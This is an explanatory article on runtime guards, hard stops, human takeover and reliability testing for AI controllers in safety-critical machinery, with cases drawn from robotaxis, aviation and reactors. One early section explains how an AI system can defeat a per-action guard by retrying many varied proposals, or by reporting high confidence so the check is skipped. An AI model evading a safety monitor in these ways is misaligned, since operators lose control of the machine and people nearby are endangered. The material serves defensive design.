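The guard also has to detect when its information is wrong. If an aircraft's navigation unit fails and reports that the aircraft is upside down, a collision-avoidance system might roll the aircraft over and pull it towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore runs integrity checks and must not act when a supporting system has failed. The tank's relay needs no such restriction, because a false high reading only turns the heater off.

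### Can the operator replace the AI system freely?

If the safety argument depends only on the guard, an operator should be able to retrain or replace the AI system without repeating the argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues worked out when this is true and found that it isn't true for guards built in a common way.

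These guards test each proposed action separately, perhaps by simulating it with random disturbances or by asking another trained model to score it. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the AI system makes one proposal, the risk is at most 5%. But many AI systems try again after a refusal, or produce a batch of candidates and use one that passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is:

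1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

This is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The AI system can defeat the guard without trying to if it keeps making varied proposals.

The figures describe the extreme case of an AI system that makes only unsafe proposals. A reasonable system would make some safe ones, but the promise was that the operator could install any AI system. The figures also depend on how the test's errors are related. If the test misjudges either every action or none, retrying adds no risk. If its mistakes never coincide, the chance that it passes an unsafe action is 50% after 10 proposals and 100% after 20.

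The result also weakens Adelard's case for having AI propose many component designs and using a conventional check to find the good one. If 50 of the designs are bad and the check is 95% reliable, at least one bad design will probably pass. The check therefore has to be far more reliable than it would for a single design.

The trouble is that a 5% error rate measures the chance of a mistake about one particular action. An AI system that can retry needs only one mistake among all the actions it might propose. Wan and colleagues restore the promise with three conditions:

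1. **The guard certifies a whole set of actions.** Before each decision, it works out everything the AI system may do, and its error rate is the chance that this set contains any unsafe action.
2. **The AI system cannot bypass the guard.** A proposal outside the set brings in the fallback controller, and there is no other route to the machinery. Nor can the AI system talk its way through. If the guard skips its check whenever the AI system reports high confidence, an AI system that always reports high confidence has no guard.
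3. **Engineers have shown in advance that the design works.** If every action comes either from a correctly certified set or from the fallback controller, the plant must stay within its limits, apart from a known residual risk.

An action is "unsafe" here if it might break a limit or leave the fallback controller unable to recover. Wan and colleagues prove that, with no bypass, the worst possible AI system can get an unsafe action through exactly as often as the set contains one. Certifying the set is therefore necessary and sufficient for controlling what gets through, whatever the AI system is. It is not strictly necessary for avoiding accidents, because an action that is unsafe in this sense may turn out to be harmless.

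Over a whole period of operation, the chance of breaking a limit is at most:

Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the guard is ever wrong about the range of states the plant could be in. Σε is the sum, over all decisions, of the chance that the guard miscalculates the permitted set. η is the residual risk from the third condition. No term describes the AI system, so the bound stays the same if the operator replaces that system, even in the middle of a run.

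If the guard calculates the set by a correct, fixed procedure with no random element, Σε is zero. The tank's filter works this way. At 180 °C it permits any power up to 44%, so the AI system cannot get 60% however many times it requests it. The limit still depends on repeatable behaviour, but in the guard rather than the AI system.

The guard also has to know enough about the plant. Suppose it measures only the current temperature, and the liquid is at 187 °C. Heating may be acceptable in a full tank, but in a half-full one the hard stop should already have acted at 184 °C. Wan and colleagues prove that in such cases:

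*r* + *w* + *d* ≥ 1

Here *r* is the risk of certifying an unsafe set when the tank is half full, *w* is the chance of wrongly refusing to heat when it is full, and *d* measures how well the guard's information distinguishes the two levels, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If *d* is 0 and the engineer wants *r* to be at most 1%, the guard must refuse at least 99% of the time when the tank is full. If *d* is 0.5, it must still refuse at least 49% of the time. Better software cannot lower these minimum refusal rates. The engineer can instead add a level gauge, allow only actions that are safe at either level, or hand over to the fallback controller whenever the level is in doubt.

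Simplex, shields and barrier filters all satisfy the conditions if their sensors reveal the plant's true state and their models are right. The proof covers a single guard through which every action passes. A plant with several guards on separate machines would need a new calculation, because the information available to one guard may depend on what the others do.

Even when the promise holds, it covers only the risk of breaking a limit, so a new AI system may still work poorly with the guard. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that a shield can disrupt an agent more if the agent trained without one, because it may have learned strategies that the shield forbids. The tank's lower limit might also need to change from 150 °C if a replacement system was trained on different data.

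Aviation practice also requires assurance of the AI system itself. Fenn and colleagues explain that when the guard must meet level A, the most demanding of five assurance levels (A to E), current processes still require at least level C for the AI. They also require evidence that the guard detects every failure of the AI under all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the guard. Isolation may keep the AI's failures from disabling the guard, but it is unclear whether anyone can bring the AI to level C or show that the guard detects every failure.

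## What should happen after a hard stop?

After the relay cuts the tank's heater, the heater can stay off indefinitely. An aircraft in flight can't simply be left off, because without engines it can only glide, and its nearest safe state is parked on the ground, perhaps hours away. If a ventilator stops, a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes.

### Choosing a safe state

Some machines stay safe after a stop only if other systems keep working. Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the plant still has to cool it. An engineer therefore needs to know how long a stopped machine stays safe and what its safety depends on.

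| Response to a stop | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The relay turns off the tank's heater | The machine needs power to prevent harm, as a ventilator does |
| Hold position | A robot arm locks its joints | The arm is pressing on something, or on someone |
| Use a fallback controller | A basic autopilot keeps an aircraft level | The fallback relies on a sensor that has failed |
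| Degrade in steps | A car slows down, leaves its lane and parks | The car misjudges what is around it |
| Hand over to a person | A driver takes the wheel | The driver is not ready |

Designers often combine these responses. If an AI system adjusts a ventilator's settings, for example, a hard stop could return the machine to a fixed breathing rate and sound an alarm. A nurse could then take over, using a hand-squeezed bag if necessary.

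Developers of self-driving cars call their stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the term only means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal. A stopped car is safe in a parking bay but not on a railway crossing. It may also become unusable while it waits. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

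### Who can end the stop?

A hard stop latches if it stays in force until someone resets it. Suppose the tank's relay does not latch, and a fault makes the AI system request full power all the time. The relay opens at 191 °C, closes when the liquid has cooled a little, and soon has to open again. If each cycle takes an hour, a single fault makes 8,760 demands on the relay in a year, but the earlier risk calculation began with one. With a latch, the same fault makes only one demand, and someone has to come and look at the tank.

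The AI system must have no way to reset the relay. Pressing the reset button should allow heating without starting it, and should do nothing while the liquid is still too hot. The relay also has to stay latched through a power cut, or switching the supply off and on would reset it.

Authority to reset the stop should depend on how much has gone wrong. If the thermostat takes over at 185 °C, control can return to the AI system automatically at 175 °C, because the switch is part of normal operation. If the relay opens at 191 °C, a technician should find out why before resetting it. If the liquid passes 200 °C, someone more senior who is not under pressure to restart production should decide, just as restarting a US reactor needs the regulator's permission.

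A stop that does not latch can be dangerous, as a crash in San Francisco showed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and ran over her. Koopman reconstructs the next few seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again by itself with the pedestrian trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

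Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software could respond to a collision by pulling over out of traffic or staying where it was, depending on the type of impact. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled over. According to Cruise, a map error contributed, because the software did not register that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was moving.

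The software never detected the pedestrian under the car. A much simpler check stopped the taxi. The pedestrian's body made one wheel slip, and the car slowed to a halt after detecting that it was not moving as it should. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

The taxi's own driving system made the first stop, so no independent guard had taken control away from it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least approval from remote staff before it moved again, and that a brief wait is justified after any collision, even if it blocks a lane. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It updated the collision-detection software, and the new version would have kept the taxi still in this case. A latch would also cover collisions that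 the updated software misjudges.

Cruise had reasons to want its cars to move promptly. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) counted almost 600 reported incidents in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly, and said this was probably a fraction of the true number. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have influenced the design, but this is conjecture.

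### How long does a person need to take over?

Suppose the tank had no relay, only an alarm at 185 °C to prompt a technician to turn the heater off. Because stored heat keeps warming the liquid after the heater is off, the technician must turn it off by 195 °C. At 0.5 °C per second, that leaves 20 seconds. In a half-full tank, the liquid warms twice as fast and the heater must be off by 190 °C, which leaves 5 seconds.

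Most measurements of how quickly people can respond come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a study, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest, so a design based on the average would not give them enough time.

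The first touch of the brake does not mean the driver has the car under control. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the warning a driver needs into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

In the compared studies, the suggested time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers about 310 m in that time, yet the UN rules described earlier require its sensors to detect obstacles at only 150 m. The car has to brake by itself for an obstacle at that range, because a person cannot take over in time. Handover suits events that the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway. But if the car asks too early, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm.

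Some cars give almost no warning before the driver must take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping systems. They signalled the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane.

Drivers who are already supervising the car don't always wait to be asked to take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars with driver assistance. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system disengaged. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five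 seconds before. The handover may not have caused this, because drivers tend to step in when a situation is already deteriorating. Either way, protection such as automatic braking should stay active for the first few seconds of manual control.

### Why better automation can make people worse at taking over

People who only watch a machine gradually lose track of what it is doing. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis which found that as automation did more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Human control of AI systems* gives two severe examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France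 flight 447. In both, the operators could not work out what had gone wrong or how to recover.

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues argue in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a paper for the European safety conference ESREL, that the transfer of control is a major hazard. They say that highly automated reactor control depends on showing that transfers between AI and people, in both directions, carry an acceptable risk. A transfer can be too slow, unintended, incorrect or incomplete. Their example, which did not involve AI, is from Arkansas Nuclear One, an American plant, in 2010. Operators did not properly complete the switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods, and the reactor's power rose excessively within about 40 seconds.

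Mascherona and colleagues then list ways a transfer of control between an AI system and a person could fail. The AI system may not recognise that it needs help, or may ask only when the process has reached a critical phase. The person may take over before understanding the state of the plant, or may make a premature reset by returning control to the AI system while the warning signs are still showing. The causes they identify include failed sensors, gaps in training data, too much or too little trust, and a display that someone has switched off. They have not yet applied this generic analysis to a real plant.

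In the 2026 conference paper *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye of the Norwegian research institute IFE doubts that people can step in after a long period of only monitoring. Their skills may fade, and a new generation of operators may never have controlled a plant by hand. One idea, which Bye admits may be too wild, is for an AI adviser to keep operators alert by giving them good and bad advice at random.

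Yet Bye also concludes that AI should not operate in a reactor's control loop without human oversight. These positions are compatible if people do not have to respond fast. For an AI controller with limited inputs and outputs, such as one that regulates the level in a tank, Bye relies on backup safety systems to handle a failure. Engineers should define the operating envelope first, then make the operator's role part of the initial design and test it in simulation. On the heated tank, the relay stops the heater within seconds, and the technician can take as long as necessary to find the cause.

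### When too many machines need help at once

Waiting for a person can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

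Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops as vehicles. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

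Some of the stopped cars blocked emergency services. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Firefighters can try to direct a stopped car with hand signals or speak to Waymo through the car. If Waymo can't move the car remotely, it can give them control, so the authority to end the stop lay with Waymo staff who were already overwhelmed.

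A stop that needs a person to release it works well if stops are rare and unrelated. Suppose ten remote workers support a fleet of robotaxis and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 1,100 requests an hour, waits are usually short. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. A power cut can cause such a jump because it affects every car in the area. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to release them in a particular order.

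Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote workers used to refuse confirmation.

The two San Francisco cases call for different safe states. After a collision that may involve a person, the car should stay still until someone has checked around and under it. At a dark junction with nobody nearby, it would do better to wait at the kerb than in the middle of the road.

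### Stops that nobody needed

A spurious stop happens when the guard acts but there is no danger, usually because a sensor is faulty or a limit is too tight. On the tank, it interrupts production and wears the relay. The tank then has to warm up again, and repeated heating and cooling strain the metal. On a larger plant, it can also put extra demands on other protection systems, as a turbine trip does on those of a reactor.

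Spurious stops also change how people behave. If the relay opens needlessly once a week and for a good reason once a year, about 52 of every 53 resets follow a false alarm. A technician will soon be tempted to press the button without checking why the relay opened, and the latch protects very little if they do. They will next be tempted to bypass the relay with a piece of wire, much as F-16 pilots might have turned off Auto GCAS.

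Engineers can make spurious stops rarer by comparing several sensors. Suppose that thermometers fail independently, and that at any moment each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading dangerously low and the same chance of reading falsely high. The arrangements then compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
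| Two, and either can stop the heater | 1 in 1 million | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Two, and both must agree | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Three, and any two can stop the heater | About 3 in 1 million | About 3 in 1 million |

With two thermometers, the engineer has to choose between reducing missed dangers and reducing false stops. Three thermometers reduce both, provided they do not share a fault such as the same calibration mistake.

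Operators sometimes have a legitimate reason to bypass a guard, such as testing it. During the bypass, the heater should be off or another device should provide the protection. A bypass that ends automatically after a set time is safer than one that somebody has to remember to remove.

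## How can the limits be verified?

The tank's safety depends on a relay, a thermostat, a trip setting of 191 °C and several assumptions about the heater. An engineer has to show four things before the operator can rely on them.

| What the engineer has to show | How it could be false on the tank | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are the right ones | The liquid gives off toxic fumes at 180 °C, and nobody set a limit for that | Hazard analysis |
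| The guard enforces them | The relay opens too late | Mathematical proof, then tests on the real equipment |
| The fallback controller works from every state in which it may take over | The thermostat takes over when the liquid is already too hot | Reachability analysis |
| The assumptions hold in service | A technician fits a more powerful heater | Monitoring |

### Are the limits the right ones?

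A guard can work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to implement the safety requirements correctly. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. In each of its two crashes, a single faulty sensor led the software to push the nose down, a hazard the designers had not dealt with.

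Hazard analysis is the search for such gaps. In one method, HAZOP, analysts take each signal in a design and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For the tank's thermometer, "late" and "wrong" lead to the allowances for delay and sensor error, and "absent" leads to a rule that a broken wire must turn the heater off. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that AI may need extra prompts, such as "is a lie". That prompt would matter if the tank's AI system also wrote maintenance notes.

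Protective devices need the same analysis because they create hazards of their own. The relief valve, for example, could scald a passing technician. No method guarantees a complete list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that analysts often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around it.

### Can an engineer prove that no command breaks a limit?

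Reachability analysis works out every state that a plant could get into, whatever the AI system does. For a full tank with the hard stop in place, it goes like this:

1. Start with every temperature at which the AI system may be in control, from 150 to 185 °C.
2. Work out where the liquid could be one second later under any heater setting. Full power adds 0.5 °C, so the top of the range becomes 185.5 °C. The bottom falls as the tank cools, which does no harm.
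3. Repeat. After 16 seconds the top of the range is 193 °C. Even a thermometer that reads 2 °C too low now shows 191 °C, so the stop begins to act.
4. Add 2 °C for the four-second delay and 5 °C for stored heat. The range stops growing at 200 °C.

These few lines of arithmetic cover every sequence of heater settings, including ones nobody would think to test. But the result depends on the model. If the model assumes a full tank, the proof succeeds, yet the same steps lead to 207 °C in a half-full tank. The engineer finds this danger only if the model lets the liquid level vary.

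The method can also expose a weak fallback controller. The thermostat takes over at 185 °C, which leaves a margin of only 0.5 °C below the relay's setting. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, the liquid can reach 192.5 °C, so the thermostat alone cannot keep it below 191 °C. The engineer could correct this by switching to the thermostat at 183 °C.

For complicated machines, software does the calculation. It usually overestimates the set of reachable states so that it never omits one, and therefore sometimes reports a danger that doesn't exist.

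The limits can be verified without analysing the AI system, which helps because such analysis can be difficult. Levy and Perl (2026) say in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact proofs about neural networks require access to the network's weights and become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

Engineers can also divide the work between proof and testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and an AI camera system, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy in clear air. When both guarantees apply, the middle reading is accurate however wrong the camera is, because it always falls within the range of the two accurate readings.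 The researchers proved this, and that a safety filter always brakes when the measured distance is too short.

The guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated conditions, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours they could show that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when they tested across all the conditions. For a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

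The gain is real, but the braking result still allows a failure in about one case in 18. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that the brakes work at least 99% of the time. Their method subtracts that possible 1% from the total, so further testing could not raise the result above 99%. The results apply to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

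The researchers wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust Claude Code's work, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean, a separate program, checks the proofs.

### Replacing the AI system with a worse one

A proof covers the engineer's model of the tank, so the real equipment still needs tests. In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose to find out whether the protection works. The most useful test here is to replace the AI system with a program that always requests full power. No other requests would heat the liquid faster, so if the relay stops the heating in time with this program, it would do so with any AI system.

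The engineer can test the trip without risking a real accident by lowering its setting from 191 °C to 91 °C. The liquid should then peak at no more than 100 °C, which is the same 9 °C margin. Afterwards, someone has to restore the original setting, and someone else should check it.

Random commands are usually a mild test. Suppose a program switches the heater to off or full power at random every second. The chance of full power throughout the four-second delay is only 1 in 16, and the heating element needs full power for longer than that to store its maximum heat. Most runs would therefore overshoot by much less than the worst case. Random commands are better at finding unanticipated faults, such as a relay that sticks when requests change rapidly.

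For a car or a walking robot, the worst command may not be obvious. Engineers use search programs to look for it, a technique called falsification. Vin and colleagues point out that these programs can find violations, but when they find none, they don't give a probability that the system is safe.

The guard needs injected faults too:

- Unplug the thermometer. The heater should go off.
- Cut the relay's own power supply. The heater should go off.
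- Hold the relay's thermometer reading at 170 °C. The hard stop cannot work, so the relief valve has to.
- Crash the AI system's computer. The thermostat should take over when the heartbeat signal stops.

### Checks that continue in service

A proof test, which is unrelated to mathematical proof, is a periodic test of a protective device, such as the yearly test of the tank's relay. It reveals faults only in the parts it exercises. If a technician sends the relay a signal that simulates a high thermometer reading, the test checks the relay but not the thermometer.

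Faults that a test misses accumulate until the equipment is replaced. On the earlier figures, a stop that breaks once in 100 years just meets its target of 5 failures in 1,000 demands if the yearly test finds every fault. If the test misses one fault in ten and the operator replaces the whole stop every ten years, the missed faults last five years on average. They add 5 failures in 1,000 demands to the 4.5 from faults the test does find, for a total of about 9.5, nearly twice the target.

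The engineer's assumptions also need checking. Each time the relay opens, the operator can record how far the temperature rises afterwards. If the rise from stored heat was 5 °C when the tank was new and is now 6 °C, the trip setting is too high, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

Aviation has a large-scale system for finding and repairing faults in aircraft already in service. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, and the US regulator orders corrections. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which such repairs make a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

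### How many tests are enough?

If the stop fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The engineer wants a stop that is too unreliable to have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

After *n* tests without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is no more than about 3/*n*. The tank's stop may fail at most 5 times in 1,000, so it needs 3/0.005 = 600 tests without a failure.

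| Failures during the tests | Tests needed to support 5 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |

The table shows that "astronomical", Bloomfield and Rushby's description of the number of tests needed after failures, is too strong for a relay that fails at random. Software is different because a failure usually reveals a design fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that engineers normally respond to a failure of reactor protection software by taking the system offline, correcting it and starting a new series of tests.

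The formula assumes that the trials resemble service. An engineer could run 600 tests on a new relay in a month and learn only that the relay works reliably while it is intact. The tank's relay is more likely to fail because it broke at some point during a year when it was not needed. To support a breakdown rate of once in 100 years, the engineer needs about 300 relay-years without a breakdown, for example from 300 identical relays in service for a year.

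The tests must also be independent. If all 600 use the same full tank and the same thermometer, they may be little better than one test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. Software can pass a long series of similar tests and still have a high probability of failure. If the software is certain to contain faults, a very long run of successes can even start to weaken the claim, because it suggests that the tests are checking the same thing.

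Conditions have to occur as often in the tests as they do in service, a point *CUBICS* (2026) makes about AI components. Suppose the stop always acts in time when the tank is full but acts too late 1 time in 20 when the tank is half full. If 5% of demands come from half-full tanks, the stop fails 2.5 times in 1,000 demands and meets the target. If a change in working practice raises that share to 20%, it fails 10 times in 1,000, with no change to the equipment.

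Finally, someone has to judge each result correctly. It is easy to tell that a relay failed to open, but harder to tell whether a monitor made the right decision about overriding a self-driving car. Salako and Muhammad discuss this problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may or may not have been necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor would not know how many were dangerous. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

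### Testing AI that does not repeat

The same formula applies to repeated runs of an AI system whose outputs vary. If 1,000 independent runs on one input produce no unsafe output, the probability of an unsafe output on that input is at most about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

A test with few runs can easily miss a rare output. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, one version of Feynman's birthplace appeared in only eight of 1,000 answers. At that rate, 100 runs would have a 45% chance of missing that version, and it would take about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

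Here too, the runs may not be independent. On a quiet server, all 1,000 might be identical and would then count as one trial. The runs need to cover the range of server loads that will occur in service.

They also cover only one input. To estimate how often an AI system fails in service, repeatable or not, an engineer has to sample many different inputs in the proportions in which they will occur and run each at least once.

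### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about once in a billion flying hours. By the formula above, testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weaker standard. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of surviving another *n* hours are about even. That still requires a billion hours of testing, which would take about 115,000 years with one copy of the system and more than a century with 1,000 copies.

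The tank avoids this problem by combining two devices that each need only modest reliability. The stop needs 600 tests, and the relief valve, which may fail 1 time in 100, needs 300. The combined figure of 5 in 100,000 is correct only if the two fail independently, and these tests do not show that they do. To support that figure directly, the engineer would have to test both devices together 60,000 times. In practice, the engineer has to use the design to argue that the devices fail independently.

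Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier study of very demanding reliability targets in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Combining tests with evidence about design and engineering practice allowed stronger claims, but these often fell short of what was needed by several orders of magnitude.

### Can statistics certify the AI system itself?

Levy and Perl propose to do for neural networks what aviation does for aircraft systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, that the system has to tolerate. A developer then uses two statistical tools to find out whether the network meets the target:

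1. RoMA takes one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies within ε.
2. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

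The approach works without access to the network's weights, and it requires someone to state the acceptable risk publicly before the test. Researchers could calculate the exact answer for a small aviation network, and RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it.

The trouble is the target. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system and a δ of one in a billion. They say that a formula called Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they do not give the number. For a margin of error *t* and a 5% or 1% chance of being wrong, α, the formula is:

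*n* = ln(1/α) ÷ (2*t*²)

With *t* at one in a billion and α at 1%, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Agreement within 1% on a small network is also no evidence of accuracy at one in a billion, a figure ten million times smaller. The aviation figure is also a rate per hour, whereas gRoMA estimates a probability per image.

Levy and Perl also report that the scores of language models given input with typing errors often do not follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee does not hold. They acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, so that an unsafe system passes. They give no measured failure rate for the braking system, and describe the case study as a proof of concept.

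The method is more plausible with a modest target. For 5 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the same formula requires about 60,000 images, which a developer could manage. That is 100 times as many as the 3/*n* rule requires, because Hoeffding's inequality gives no tighter bound when the record has no errors. Such a certificate could support an AI system that has a guard, but not one that has to prevent disasters by itself.

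### What if the safety case is wrong?

Every figure so far assumes that the analysis behind it is sound. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, include the possibility that it isn't:

risk ≤ *p* × *q*(low) + (1 − *p*) × *q*(high)

Here *p* is the assessor's confidence that the safety claim is true, *q*(low) is the claimed probability of an accident, and *q*(high) is the worst credible probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claimed probability is 1 in a billion, the assessor is 99% sure that the claim is true, and the worst credible probability is 1 in 1,000. The assessor should then put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applied the same reasoning to the safety of the Large Hadron Collider.

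The claim for the tank is 5 overheatings in 100,000 years. Suppose the engineer is 95% sure of it, and thinks that if some mistake has disabled both devices, the tank might overheat once in ten years. The formula then gives about 5 overheatings in 1,000 years, 100 times the claimed rate. A relay ten times more reliable would hardly change this, because nearly all the risk comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong.

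Two things do reduce it. The first is a backup claim that holds even if the main claim fails. If the engineer added a fuse that melts when the heater gets too hot, and could show that the tank would overheat at most once in 1,000 years even if the main analysis was wrong, the risk would fall to about 1 in 10,000 a year. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) argues that even modest claims of this kind help during early operation. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that regulators already like to see such material, which they would not need if they were certain of the main claim.

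The other is operating experience. The longer a system runs without an accident, the lower the estimated chance of one, but the estimate falls slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident that the chance of an accident is no more than 1 in 100,000 per demand still needs about 1,000 demands without an accident to justify a figure of 1 in 10,000.

The formula's inputs are judgements. Nobody has a good measurement of how often safety cases are wrong, and Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect that historical data. But whatever the exact values, once the claimed risk is much smaller than the doubt about the claim, claiming an even smaller risk achieves almost nothing.

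### Do engineers need to understand the system, or only to measure it?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems require "near-complete understanding" of how they work. Their reason is partly mathematical. If engineers know nothing about a system, *n* hours without a failure justify confidence in only about *n* more failure-free hours. If good design and analysis have made them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same *n* hours justify confidence in about 10*n* more. A new system that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year then needs only 10,000 hours of failure-free tests, and each year of operation without a failure supports confidence in the next.

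Early users bear more risk under this scheme, and it works only if the initial confidence is justified. Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, objects to the scheme when it relies on testing and experience alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can have such confidence in a trained network, and that random tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour "deliver very low confidence". They would therefore put as little trust as possible in the AI system and surround it with guards that engineers understand.

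Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures of machine-learning models are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect model, and that existing methods of proof do not scale to large networks. They conclude that engineers should aim for provable statistical guarantees by measuring how often the model is wrong on inputs sampled as they would occur in service, then calculating what that error rate means for the whole system.

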